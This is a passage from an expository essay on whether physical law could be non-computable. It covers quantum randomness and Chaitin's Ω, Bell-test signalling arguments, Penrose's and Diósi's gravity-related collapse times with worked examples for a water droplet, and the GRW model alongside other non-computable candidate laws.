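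Fair coin tosses produce a sequence like Ω with probability zero. Suppose some program, given a sequence of fair tosses, had a one-in-a-million chance of using them to answer every halting question correctly. One can prove that after some particular string of opening tosses, its chance would be above one half. Somebody could write that string into the program, and by the 1956 theorem an ordinary machine could then solve the halting problem. Since no machine can, the chance must be exactly zero for this program and every other.

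So collapse by pure chance and collapse by a law that followed the digits of Ω pass the same computable tests. Pure chance gives non-computable results that almost certainly contain no answers to the halting problem, whereas the law's results would be fixed in advance and would contain all the answers.

### Outcomes that have no value in advance

According to probability theory, random results are *almost certainly* non-computable. Several researchers, including Cristian Calude, Karl Svozil and Alastair Abbott, have tried to prove from quantum theory that they are *always* non-computable.

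Their argument uses a system with three basic states, called a qutrit, because the mathematics fails for systems with two, such as the spin of an electron. A measurement can test a qutrit along three perpendicular directions at once, and exactly one of them gives "yes". In 1967 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that the answers cannot all exist before the measurement if the answer for each direction must be the same whichever other two are tested with it. This is because no assignment of "yes" and "no" to all directions gives exactly one "yes" in every perpendicular set of three.

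Kochen and Specker's theorem does not identify which directions lack a definite answer. Abbott, Calude, Conder and Svozil addressed this in *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012). In the later form of the result, a qutrit prepared in the state ψ has a definite answer for the direction ψ, but none for any direction that is neither parallel nor perpendicular to it. The result still holds with small errors in the direction, which is important for a real instrument.

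Going from "no answer in advance" to "non-computable" takes one more assumption. *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues, 2023) calls it the epr principle, after a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Under this principle, if repeated measurements generate a computable sequence, the measured quantity had a definite value each time. The chosen quantity has no definite value, so the sequence cannot be computable. In fact, even a program that may decline to predict some results, but never predicts one wrongly, can make only finitely many predictions in the whole infinite sequence.

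The argument relies mainly on the EPR principle. Pure chance could produce an endless row of zeros, though with probability zero, and the principle excludes this. A computable collapse law, such as one in which the digits of π determine the results, would create each result at the moment of collapse, so a predictable sequence would not show that the values existed beforehand. The principle rules out such a law by assumption. Followers of Bohm would reject another premise, that a definite result does not depend on what else one measures at the same time. In Bohm's theory it depends on the whole arrangement of the apparatus.

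### Quantum bits against software

Calude, Dinneen, Dumitrescu and Svozil looked for a difference in actual data in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010). They had 50 strings of about four billion (2³²) bits each. Ten came from Quantis, a commercial quantum device, ten from a quantum optics group in Vienna, ten each from the programs Mathematica and Maple, and ten from the digits of π. A companion paper, *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (2009), explains that they turned π into bits by dropping two of the ten decimal digits and writing each of the remaining eight as three bits.

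The "book stack" test, which looks for signs that a string is compressible, showed the clearest differences. Quantis averaged about 90,000, against 28,000 to 54,000 for the others, and differed significantly from all four. One of those four was the quantum source in Vienna, so quantum randomness alone cannot explain the difference. Another test found no significant difference between any two sources.

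Later experiments used a test more closely connected with computability, based on the kind of primality test described above for the number 9. Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that the primality test never mistakes a composite number for a prime if the bases come from a long enough string that is close to incompressible. No program can produce an endless supply of such strings. Experimenters can therefore compare different sources of strings by feeding the strings to the primality test and counting the mistakes, or "Z-liars".

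*Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude, Dinneen and Huang, 2018) reported mostly inconclusive results. The tests mainly used Carmichael numbers, which fool simpler primality tests, but even for the smallest of these, 561, a single mistake would be expected only after reading more than 70 × 2³² bits. In 2020, Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer tested two quantum generators, with strings of only 2²⁶ bits, and found no clear advantage over software.

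Agüero Trejo and colleagues then built a generator based on the qutrit theorem. Their qutrit is a superconducting circuit cooled to about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero. Microwave pulses put it into a superposition of its three lowest energy levels, a detector reads the level, and the cycle repeats every 3.2 microseconds. They compared ten strings of 2³² bits from the circuit with ten from Python's standard generator and ten from SHA3, a cryptographic function. They tested the odd composite numbers below 50, and only 9, 15 and 25 produced mistakes. For 9, the average number of mistakes was 536 with the circuit, 260 with Python and 266 with SHA3. For 15, it was 132, 58 and 60. The difference between the circuit and the software had a p-value of 0.0047, just below their threshold of 0.005, and they report it as the first experimental demonstration of "strong incomputability".

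The data do not support this conclusion. Chaitin and Schwartz proved that a nearly incompressible string produces no mistakes, so more mistakes hardly suggest better randomness. Agüero Trejo and colleagues argue that the circuit supplies a larger variety of bases, which gives the test more chances to find mistakes. But the two software generators agree closely with each other, and if a quick test like this one could distinguish SHA3's output from fair coin tosses, cryptographers would consider SHA3 broken. More likely, the circuit's bits were not quite like fair coin tosses.

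The circuit's detector is one possible cause of the doubling, since it identified the three levels correctly 95, 88 and 78 per cent of the time. For the number 9, the test uses 40 bits at a time to make 13 bases of three bits each. It gives a wrong answer only if every base is 1 or 8, so that every group of three bits is 000 or 111. A source that favours one bit over the other produces more of these 40-bit blocks, and a split of 57 to 43 would roughly double their number. This would not easily explain why the count for 15 also doubled, so there may be another cause. Computability theory does not predict a doubling in either case.

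No experiment of this kind could have settled the matter, since a computer can print any finite record. Adding a finite number of digits to the start of an infinite sequence does not change whether the sequence is computable, so any recorded digits could have either a computable or a non-computable continuation. A computable sequence can also look random. David Champernowne's sequence, formed by writing out 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on in order, contains every pattern of digits as often in the long run as fair coin tosses would.

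We also cannot establish that a finite string is incompressible by examining it. Most strings are incompressible, because there are too few short programs to generate them all, but Chaitin proved that any given consistent system of axioms can establish this for only finitely many strings. A test can detect a compressible or biased source, but a source that passes may still be a computer program.

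### Determinism without faster-than-light signals

Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, reach non-computability without testing sequences for randomness. They start from a Bell test, in which two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, share pairs of entangled particles. In each round, each of them uses a random bit (x for Alice, y for Bob) to choose one of two measurements, and gets a result of 0 or 1 (a for Alice, b for Bob). They win the round if a and b are equal, except when x and y are both 1, when they win if a and b differ. If the particles carry their results with them and cannot influence each other, the pair can win at most 75 per cent of the rounds on average. Quantum theory allows about 85 per cent, and experiments have exceeded the 75 per cent limit.

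A deterministic law can reproduce this only if one particle's result depends on the distant experimenter's choice. That dependence alone does not let Alice send Bob a message. Imagine a law that wins every round. In round n, Alice's result is the nth binary digit of π, and Bob's is the same digit, reversed if x and y are both 1. Bob's results look like fair coin tosses whatever Alice does. But if he guesses that the law uses π, he can set y to 1 and compare his result with the digit. They agree if Alice chose 0 and differ if she chose 1, so he learns her choice at once, however far away she is.

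Bendersky and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without a lucky guess, as long as the law is computable and he knows a limit on how long the computation takes. He lists all programs that run within that limit and adopts the first one that fits his results so far. When it makes a wrong prediction, he moves on to the next one that fits. After finitely many mistakes he has a program that works, although he never knows this for certain.

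Bob must know Alice's choices to learn the law, but her choices must also carry her message. They therefore divide the rounds into learning rounds, with choices they agreed beforehand, and signalling rounds, in which Alice enters her message. They cannot alternate the two kinds, because a program might fit all the odd rounds and be wrong in all the even ones. The schedule must be unpredictable to any program that keeps to the time limit. Alice and Bob can compute such a schedule by using somewhat more time than the limit allows. Bob may need an enormous number of rounds, but the number does not depend on the distance between them, so if they are far enough apart, the message arrives before light could.

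So a deterministic law that reproduces the Bell correlations and never permits faster-than-light signals must be non-computable. This is probably the strongest support for Penrose's idea from established physics, and it does not depend on Gödel's theorem. It is also a reason to prefer the digits of a non-computable number to the digits of π as a hidden law for measurement results.

The time limit is the most questionable assumption. Without it the method fails, because no single procedure can learn every computable function. Bendersky and colleagues defend it by citing an upper bound on how fast a physical system can compute, which for a kilogram of matter is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. But that bound applies to computers made of matter, and it is not obvious that a law of nature must produce outcomes in the same way. Without the bound, Alice and Bob could still succeed by guessing a high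 enough limit, so a computable law would prevent signals only while their guess was too low.

The more important assumption is determinism. The theorem does not apply if measurement results are pure chance, as in textbook quantum mechanics. Bendersky and colleagues point out that it does not rule out Bohm's theory either, because nobody can know the theory's random starting conditions and Bob therefore has nothing to learn.

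A related result assumes neither determinism nor the time limit. In the idealized game that the players always win, suppose that Alice's results form a computable sequence. Bob could then calculate them and, whenever he chose y = 1, read off Alice's choice by comparing her result with his own. So if no signals are possible and her choices are non-computable, her results must be non-computable too. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) extends the argument to correlations that laboratories can produce. *Causality* (2016) considers experimenters who take their choices from a number such as Ω, in which case at least one of the two particles must produce a non-computable sequence. The argument assumes non-computable choices, so it cannot show that nature contains anything non-computable.

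Even if both of Bendersky and colleagues' assumptions hold, they require a much weaker law than Penrose needs. The law's results only have to be impossible for Bob to learn. A list of random digits fixed at the beginning of the universe would be enough, and it would almost certainly help a mathematician no more than coin tosses would.

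## Penrose's estimate of when gravity would make a superposition collapse

The theorems on randomness concern which result a measurement gives. Penrose also needs to explain when a superposition ends, because present theory has no rule for which interactions count as measurements. An electron can pass through a magnet and stay in a superposition, but nobody has ever seen a detector's pointer in one. Penrose thinks mass makes the difference, and in 1996 he estimated how long a superposition of two arrangements of mass should last.

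Richard Feynman had already suspected in the 1950s that gravity might be involved. Christian's *Why the Quantum Must Yield to Gravity* quotes his suggestion that quantum mechanics might fail for objects of around 10⁻⁵ grams, which contain about 10¹⁸ particles. Feynman got this figure by combining the constants of nature into a mass, while Penrose's estimate comes from a conflict between the principles of quantum theory and general relativity.

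### Two places and two space-times

Suppose that a small ball is in a superposition of two places, left and right, and that it would stay at rest if it were in only one of them. Each of the two states is then stationary, which means that it has a definite energy E and obeys

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Eψ

Such a state changes only by a complex factor of size 1, so nothing measurable about it changes. The energy E is the same in both places and U is linear, so if we ignore gravity, the sum of the two states obeys the same equation with the same E. The superposition would then last forever.

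The symbol ∂/∂t compares the state at one place now with the state at the same place a moment later, so it is meaningful only if "the same place" is well defined. Ordinary quantum mechanics defines it by assuming a fixed background of space and time, but general relativity has no such background. Einstein took a long time to accept this. Christian recounts that between 1913 and 1915 Einstein rejected the kind of equations he needed because they seemed to allow infinitely many solutions for a region without matter. The solutions differed only in which point had which curvature. He eventually realized that they all describe one physical situation, because a point of space-time has no identity apart from the geometry around it. This is part of the principle of general covariance.

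The ball's two positions correspond to two differently curved space-times. Each space-time has its own rule for moving forward in time while the geometry stays the same, which physicists call a time-like Killing vector. The superposition would need one rule for both, which requires matching the points of one space-time to the points of the other, and general covariance allows no exact way to do this. As a result, neither the operation ∂/∂t nor the energy is quite well defined for the superposition.

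For a small ball the two space-times are almost identical, and the walls of the laboratory are a good guide to which points correspond. Penrose therefore estimates the error in an approximate matching. He works in the Newtonian limit of slow bodies and weak gravity, where both space-times can share one measure of time, although the matching of places remains ambiguous. A grain of dust near the ball falls to the left in one space-time and to the right in the other. Let g₁ and g₂ be the accelerations of free fall in the two cases. Since Einstein's theory treats free fall as the natural, unforced motion, Penrose takes the difference between g₁ and g₂ at each point as the local size of the error. He squares it and adds it up over all space. Dividing by Newton's constant G turns the total into an energy:

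E_G = (1/8πG) ∫ |g₁ − g₂|² d³x

The same quantity can be written in terms of the mass densities ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the two arrangements:

E_G = (G/2) ∫∫ [ρ₁(x) − ρ₂(x)] [ρ₁(y) − ρ₂(y)] / |x − y| d³x d³y

For a rigid body, this is again the energy needed to pull two coinciding copies apart. There is just one body, and the second copy is only part of the calculation.

Penrose interprets E_G as an uncertainty in the energy of the superposition and compares the superposition to an unstable nucleus. Beryllium-8, for example, splits into two helium nuclei after an average of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. Its energy has a spread of 5.6 electronvolts, and the spread multiplied by the lifetime is ħ. If the same relation holds for the superposition, its lifetime is τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

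### A droplet of water

Take a droplet of water with radius R = 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), in a superposition of two places much farther apart than its own size. Its mass M is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. The gravitational energy between two coinciding uniform balls is −(6/5)GM²/R, and between two distant ones it is almost zero, so

E_G ≈ (6/5) GM²/R ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³³ joules

Since ħ is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, τ is about 0.075 seconds. Oosterkamp and Zaanen (2014), in *A clock containing a massive object in a superposition of states*, get a few seconds for an object of the same radius. Their time is longer because they assume a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about a quarter of the droplet's, and τ is inversely proportional to the square of the mass.

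The mass of a droplet is proportional to R³, so E_G is proportional to R⁶/R = R⁵, and τ is proportional to 1/R⁵. A droplet of radius 0.1 micrometres should stay in a superposition for about two hours, and one of 10 micrometres for less than a millionth of a second. For a single proton, Christian reports a lifetime of a few million years. This steep dependence would explain why experimenters often observe superpositions of atoms but never of pointers. For a one-milligram pointer, treated as a ball of water and displaced by more than its own width, τ is below 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

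An electron's spin, however, involves almost no displacement of mass. Penrose thinks its state collapses in a measurement because the electron becomes entangled with something heavier, such as a pointer. The pointer's two positions make the whole superposition unstable, and the electron's state collapses along with the pointer's. If no instrument is present, the surrounding air can have the same effect, since the displaced molecules also have mass. Decoherence and collapse would then usually happen in the same circumstances, but only collapse would leave a single alternative.

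E_G also depends on the distance between the two positions. If the two positions of the one-micrometre droplet just touch, E_G is 7/12 of its maximum. If their centres are only a tenth of the radius apart, E_G is about 1/250 of its maximum, and τ grows to about 19 seconds.

These figures treat water as a smooth substance, although nearly all of its mass is in atomic nuclei. If nuclei were points, E_G would be infinite, and every superposition of ordinary matter would collapse instantly. Penrose avoids this by using the mass distribution of the actual quantum state, in which each nucleus is spread over a small region. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives the width of this region as about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen. With a similar spread, the nuclei would add only about a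 millionth to the droplet's E_G. The spread matters much more when the displacement is about as small as the spread itself.

Even such weak gravity could plausibly have an effect. The droplet's pull at its own surface is about 35 trillion times weaker than the Earth's, but ħ is also tiny, and τ is one tiny quantity divided by another. Oosterkamp and Zaanen make the same point with clocks near a ball of radius 5 micrometres, in a superposition of two sizes that differ by 15 per cent in volume. Clocks near the two versions would disagree by only 4 parts in 10³⁵. However, the quantum phase of a body turns at a rate set by its whole rest energy, Mc², which for this ball is about 3 × 10³⁹ radians a second. After roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second, the disagreement between the clocks amounts to a whole radian of phase. Oosterkamp and Zaanen suggest that the superposition collapses at about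 that time, and a refined version of their calculation agrees with Penrose's estimate.

### Diósi's random gravitational field

The physicist Lajos Diósi derived the same lifetime in the 1980s, before Penrose did. Diósi (2021) explains both derivations in *On the conjectured gravity-related collapse rate E_Δ/ħ of massive quantum superpositions*. His own starts from the question of how accurately instruments that obey quantum theory could measure a gravitational field.

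Suppose that the instrument is a freely falling test body of mass M, spread over a region of size r, which the experimenter watches for a time T. The uncertainty principle makes its momentum uncertain by about ħ/r, so the measured acceleration is uncertain by about ħ/(MrT). A heavier body reduces this error. But its own gravity also disturbs the field, and because its position is uncertain, this adds an error of about GM/r². The best choice of M makes the two errors equal, which gives

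δg ≈ √(ħG/VT)

where V = r³ is the volume of the region. Diósi proposed that this limit on measurement is a real vagueness in gravity itself. In his model the gravitational potential fluctuates at random everywhere, even in empty space.

The droplet shows why the two approaches agree. For a cube one micrometre wide and a time of 0.075 seconds, δg is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared, which is roughly the strength of the droplet's own gravity at its surface. The droplet's lifetime is therefore about the time the best possible instrument would need to tell its two gravitational fields apart.

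The fluctuations act differently on the two parts of a superposition, so their phases drift apart at random. The average squared difference between the phases grows in proportion to E_G t/ħ, and it becomes large after a time of about ħ/E_G. Diósi turned this into a full dynamical equation:

dρ̂/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ̂] − (G/2ħ) ∫∫ [μ(x), [μ(y), ρ̂]] / |x − y| d³x d³y

Here ρ̂ is the density operator, which gives the probabilities of all measurement results, μ(x) is the operator for the mass density at x, and [A, B] means AB − BA. The first term on the right is U, and the second makes superpositions of different mass arrangements decay. For a droplet in the state 0.6 |left⟩ + 0.8 |right⟩, with no other disturbances, the probability of "sum" in the interference measurement described earlier would be 0.5 + 0.48e^(−t/τ). It starts at 0.98, drops to 0.68 after 0.075 seconds and is almost exactly 0.5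 after half a second.

An equation for probabilities cannot by itself show that the droplet ends up in one place, because decoherence leads to the same probabilities. Diósi's model therefore also contains a second equation, which includes randomness, for the state of each droplet. Under this equation, each droplet ends up in one place. Chance alone decides which place, so a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate the process.

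Penrose has no equation of this kind. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, write that Diósi proposed a dynamics, while Penrose proposed a criterion for when a superposition becomes unstable. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* calls the two theories fundamentally distinct and says their shared collapse time may be a coincidence. The distinction matters for experiments. Diósi's fluctuations shake every charged particle, so matter should emit faint radiation, but Penrose's lifetime alone does not imply any radiation. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this radiation and ruled out the version of Diósi's model that uses Penrose's rule for the spread of nuclei.

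Neither derivation settles the numerical factor in E_G. *Towards a theory of wavefunction collapse Part 1* (2017) argues that a consistent derivation gives the factor of ½ used here, not the 1 of the original papers. Diósi and Antoine Tilloy also obtained ½ from a model in which hidden detectors continuously measure the mass everywhere and the random results produce the gravitational field. In some calculations, Penrose uses a convention that makes E_G 8π (about 25) times larger, which would shorten the droplet's lifetime from 75 milliseconds to 3. This difference is less serious than it sounds, because halving the droplet's radius would more than make up for it.

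### Objections to the argument

Even if the superposed space-times conflict with general covariance, it doesn't follow that they collapse. Gao (2018) argues in *Does gravity induce wavefunction collapse?* that the comparison with an unstable nucleus is too weak to show that they do. A nucleus decays in an ordinary space-time, where energy and the passage of time are well defined. Its decay also follows from U, and its surroundings can slow or even prevent it. The collapse that Penrose proposes is spontaneous, random and nonlinear, and its energy uncertainty has a different origin.

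Gao adds that collapse would come too late to resolve the conflict. If a superposition of two space-times makes no sense, it also makes no sense during the time τ before collapse, so physicists would need a consistent description of it for that period. Once they had one, there would be no conflict left for collapse to remove. Penrose can reply that the superposition is only slightly ill defined, and that the defect takes a time of about τ to have an effect. He admits that he has found it hard to make this idea unambiguous. Without a theory of the intermediate stage, Gao's objection to the derivation stands, but it doesn't show that the formula is wrong, and Gao himself finds the lifetimes it gives realistic.

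*Quantum superposition of spacetimes obeys Einstein's Equivalence Principle* (2021) denies that there is a conflict. The equivalence principle holds that no experiment in a small enough freely falling laboratory can detect gravity, and the paper extends this to laboratories in a superposition, with each part falling freely in its own space-time. *Watching the Clocks* (2022) replies that Penrose already applies the principle separately in each branch. The extended principle does not solve his problem, which is how to match the branches with each other.

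Christian accepts Penrose's reasoning for full general relativity but not the step to Newtonian gravity. He argues that in a strictly Newtonian world the conflict disappears, so the energy uncertainty is zero and the superposition never collapses. He would look for the effect in superposed masses that rotate relative to each other. In Diósi's account of the argument, some ambiguity survives in the Newtonian limit, because a shared time does not determine which places in the two superposed spacetimes correspond. The dispute affects every figure for the droplet, since they all come from the Newtonian formula.

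*On Penrose's theory of objective gravitationally induced wave function reduction* (Gallego Torromé, 2021) raises a more formal difficulty. The acceleration g₂ belongs to the second space-time, so subtracting it from g₁ at "the same point" already assumes the matching that general covariance forbids. Penrose intends the difference as a measure of the error, but Gallego Torromé argues that a proper measure must also add up the error over the superposition's lifetime. That total is E_G × τ, which is about ħ for a proton and a cat alike. Small systems would then violate general covariance as much as large ones, although Penrose wanted to preserve the principle as far as possible.

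The equality holds only for superpositions that last for the whole of τ. A neutron's superposition, with a predicted lifetime of millions of years, builds up only a tiny fraction of ħ in an experiment lasting a thousandth of a second. One could therefore read Gallego Torromé's result as a threshold for collapse, reached when the violation of general covariance grows to about ħ. That reading fits the formula, but it makes general covariance only approximate, and Penrose's argument began by taking the principle very seriously.

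A theory of collapse must also say which states a superposition collapses to. Mathematically, |left⟩ is itself a superposition of |left⟩ + |right⟩ and |left⟩ − |right⟩, so the theory needs a reason to prefer states with a definite place. In 1998 Penrose proposed that the preferred states are the stationary solutions of the Schrödinger–Newton equation. This equation adds to the ordinary one the gravitational pull of a body's own spread-out wave function, which keeps the body compact. Gao objects that if an electron's mass is spread out, its charge should be too. The electron would then repel itself strongly enough to spoil the accurate predictions for the light from hydrogen, though he grants that a strict calculation may be needed to show this.

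### Classical and quantum reality

Relativity creates another problem for any physical collapse. Suppose a ball in two places collapses to the left. The ball becomes definitely located on the left, and the possibility of finding it on the right ends. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which of these distant events happens first. For one observer, the right-hand possibility ends while the left-hand one is still uncertain, so it seems the ball might vanish. For another, the ball is definitely on the left while it could still turn up on the right.

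In a paper dated November 2025, Penrose responds by distinguishing two kinds of reality. In what he calls classical reality, the ball was on the left from the moment the superposition began. In quantum reality, both alternatives continue until the collapse, when the right-hand one ends. The outcome applies to times before the collapse, and he accepts that this looks like an effect preceding its cause.

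Penrose separates the two kinds by what one can find out about a system. One can reliably measure the state of a classical system, but can only test whether a quantum system is in a particular state. For example, an electron in the state 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩ is certain to pass the test if the experimenter measures its spin along an axis tilted by about 106 degrees from the vertical. An experimenter who suspects this state can confirm it, but no measurement on a single electron would reveal the axis to someone who did not know it. Penrose still counts the state as real because the result of the test is certain.

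In Penrose's account, measuring one of two entangled particles can fix the state of the other at an earlier time. Suppose Alice on the Earth and Bob on the Moon each have one of two electrons whose spins are certain to be opposite. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between them. If Alice finds "up", Bob's electron must be "down". An observer moving fast enough in the right direction would judge her measurement to be simultaneous with a moment on the Moon almost 1.3 seconds earlier, so Penrose concludes that Bob's electron was already "down" by then. By the same reasoning, Bob's measurement would fix the state of Alice's electron about 1.3 seconds before he makes it. Penrose finds this "extremely peculiar" but sees no contradiction in it, and he suggests checking whether it stays consistent in more complicated cases. Nobody can observe the backward influence directly, because nobody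 can read off an unknown quantum state, but it has indirect effects, such as the correlations in Bell tests.

Penrose also hopes to avoid the heating that Diósi's model predicts. In that model each collapse is a jump, and many jumps warm matter up. In Penrose's picture, the ball's classical history is smooth throughout, so he expects no heating. But the paper contains diagrams but no law of motion, so nobody can yet calculate whether he is right.

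The paper also does not explain why the ball was on the left and not on the right, and neither does the 1996 argument. Swapping ρ₁ and ρ₂ in the formula for E_G reverses the sign of both brackets and leaves the energy unchanged, so the formula cannot favour either place. The formula also does not contain the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, and Penrose takes the probabilities from the Born rule. A law of pure chance, a computable law and a non-computable law could therefore all give the same lifetime τ.

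## Proposals for a law of collapse that no computer could simulate

Penrose's formula gives a time for collapse but leaves the result to the Born rule. A complete law would also have to determine how each collapse happens. Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber published a law of this kind in 1986, and a computer can simulate it.

### A collapse law that a computer can run

In the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber (GRW) model, every particle obeys U almost all the time. At random moments, on average once in 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) for each particle, the wave function suffers a "hit". The hit multiplies it by a bell-shaped curve

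exp(−(q − c)² / 2r²)

where q is the particle's position, c is the centre of the hit and r is 10⁻⁷ metres. The result is then scaled up so that the total probability is 1 again. Little of the wave function survives more than a few r from the centre. The centre is random too, and it is likeliest to fall where the Born rule makes the particle likeliest to be found.

A lone proton is almost never hit, but one hit on any particle in a large body is enough to collapse the whole body. The one-micrometre water droplet is again in the state 0.6 |left⟩ + 0.8 |right⟩, with the two places 10 micrometres apart. It contains about 2.5 trillion protons and neutrons, all on the left in one term and all on the right in the other. If one of them is hit and the hit is centred on the left, the right-hand term is multiplied by less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves the whole droplet on the left. The first hit is centred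 on the left with probability 0.36. It takes a little over an hour on average to occur, whereas Penrose's formula gives a collapse time of 0.075 seconds. In a one-milligram pointer, the first hit takes less than 20 microseconds on average.

Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber chose the two constants, 10¹⁶ seconds and 10⁻⁷ metres, so that atoms would obey U and pointers would not, rather than deriving them from a deeper theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the model "phenomenological" in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) because nothing ties it to gravity or to any other known part of physics.

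A computer with a coin can simulate the model as follows.

1. Toss the coin to choose when the next hit comes and which particle it strikes.

2. Calculate how the state changes under U until then.

3. Calculate the probabilities of the possible centres, and toss the coin to choose one.

4. Multiply by the bell-shaped curve, rescale, and go back to step 1.

Apart from its random outcomes, the GRW model is computable if the forces and the starting state are. By the 1956 theorem on machines that toss coins, GRW collapses could not help a brain solve a non-computable problem. So collapse can be a real physical event, and happen without an observer, in a world where nothing is non-computable except the results of chance.

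This model can easily be made non-computable by replacing the coin tosses with the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω. The digits fix the time and centre of every hit in advance, no program can print the list of hits, and the results pass every computable test of randomness. But nobody would propose this as physics. Countless other sequences would work equally well, the digits have nothing to do with the bodies they act on, and the law needs a single order for all the hits in the universe, which relativity does not provide. A serious proposal needs a physical reason for the non-computability.

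### A universe made of tiles

Penrose's own example of a non-computable law, in *Shadows of the Mind*, uses polyominoes, which are figures made of equal squares joined edge to edge, like the pieces in Tetris. Some sets of polyominoes, with unlimited copies of each, can cover an infinite plane without gaps or overlaps, and others cannot. Solomon Golomb proved in 1970, building on work by Robert Berger, that no algorithm can decide for every finite set whether it can cover the plane.

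If a set of tiles cannot tile the plane, a computer can confirm this by trying to cover larger and larger squares until it reaches one that the tiles cannot cover. If the set does tile the plane, this search never ends. "This set tiles the plane" is therefore a Π1 sentence.

Penrose imagines a universe in which time passes in separate steps and the next state depends on whether a certain set tiles the plane. In one such universe, all the finite sets are numbered S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, and the state is a pair of numbers (a, b). If S_a tiles the plane, the next state is (a + 1, b). Otherwise it is (b, a + 1). If S₀ and S₁ tile the plane and S₂ does not, a universe that starts at (0, 0) goes through (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3). The rule is deterministic, but no program can calculate the whole history, because the history shows which sets tile the plane.

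The example proves that a precise, deterministic law can be non-computable. It is not a model of collapse, since it contains no masses, superpositions or probabilities. Its rule also depends at every step on a fact about an infinite plane, while the known laws of physics work from the present state. Palmer (2021), in *Bell's Theorem, Non-Computability and Conformal Cyclic Cosmology*, quotes Penrose as seeing some reason in physics itself to expect such a law, because "the true quantum gravity theory might be non-computable".

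### Sums over four-dimensional spaces

That hope goes back to the American relativity theorists Robert Geroch and James Hartle. In *Computability and Physical Theories* (1986), they call a number measurable if a technician, given instructions, raw materials and any allowed error, can do an experiment that gives the number to within that error. A technician can measure π, for example, by turning a metal disk on a lathe and dividing its circumference by its diameter. The ratio of two rods already lying on the table does not count, because somebody could have cut them to any ratio. Every computable number is measurable, since the technician can build a computer to calculate it. Geroch and Hartle argue that the measurable numbers that familiar physical theories specify are also computable.

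Quantum gravity may be different. In one approach, physicists calculate the average value of a quantity A by adding up contributions from every possible four-dimensional space-time:

⟨A⟩ = Σ A[𝒢] e^(−I[𝒢]) / Σ e^(−I[𝒢])

Here 𝒢 is a space-time geometry, and its action I[𝒢] determines its weight in the sum. The sum includes space-times with different topologies, as a sphere and a ring doughnut have.

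To give the sum a meaning, one can build each space-time from simple blocks, much as one can build a surface from triangles. A computer would list all the ways to assemble blocks with n corners, discard those that do not form a proper space, remove duplicates, and add up the rest. Duplicates arise because different assemblies can have the same topology. For example, four triangles can form a tetrahedron and eight can form an octahedron, but both are topologically spheres.

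For surfaces, a computer can find the duplicates. The number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles is 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 for the tetrahedron and 6 − 12 + 8 = 2 for the octahedron, but 0 for any doughnut. A computer can identify any closed surface from this number and whether the surface has two distinct sides. But in 1958 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of four-dimensional spaces, whether they have the same topology.

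If ⟨A⟩ were both measurable and non-computable, the theory would still make definite predictions, but physicists might need one new idea to improve their accuracy from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and another to reach 0.1 per cent. Geroch and Hartle think this would be an inconvenience but "far from a disaster for physics". Hartle later added, in *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, that methods which can sort spaces of fewer than 100 blocks would probably fail for spaces of up to 10,000.

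But the failure of one method does not prove that a number is non-computable. Geroch and Hartle illustrate this with a sum in which the nth program contributes 3⁻ⁿ divided by the number of steps it takes to halt, or nothing if it never halts. Finding every number of steps would require solving the halting problem. Yet the sum is computable, because the programs still running after a million steps together contribute less than a millionth, so a machine can ignore them at that precision. The right theory might also count duplicates separately, in which case nobody would have to find them. Hartle reports that some physicists took the suspected non-computability as a reason to modify the theory until it was clearly computable.

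Even a non-computable ⟨A⟩ would fall short of what Penrose needs. It is an average, so it is more like the odds of a measurement than the choice of a result, and the calculation includes no collapse. The water droplet's two space-times also differ only in curvature, and only slightly. They have the same topology, so Markov's theorem does not apply to them. Penrose's use of the theorem relies on hypothetical superpositions of whole spaces, and van Meter, in *The world problem*, describes the argument as heuristic.

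### An oracle that may decline to answer

The tile universe would serve as an oracle for Π1 sentences. Penrose thinks such an oracle is not enough to model human understanding, for the Gödelian reason given earlier, and does not seem necessary either.

Penrose's "cautious oracle" is meant to be closer to an ideal mathematician. It also accepts more complicated sentences, such as Goodstein's theorem. It may answer "true" or "false", always correctly, or it may report that it cannot answer, or run forever without responding.

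This description limits the oracle's answers but does not determine them. A device that always reports failure fits it, and so does one that settles every Π1 sentence. Penrose would need a rule for when the oracle answers. He also says that Gödel's reasoning defeats this oracle too. He concludes that understanding involves an endless ability to "stand back" from any structure and think about it, and he cannot yet see how to build that into a physical theory.

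### Palmer's fractals

Tim Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, has looked for non-computability in the mathematics of chaos. Geroch and Hartle's paper helped motivate the model in his 1995 paper, *A Local Deterministic Model of Quantum Spin Measurement*. In the model, a deterministic, non-linear law drives the electron's state towards one of two end conditions, "up" or "down". Every starting state that leads to "up" has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to "down", and vice versa, so no finite number of digits of the starting state is enough to determine the result.

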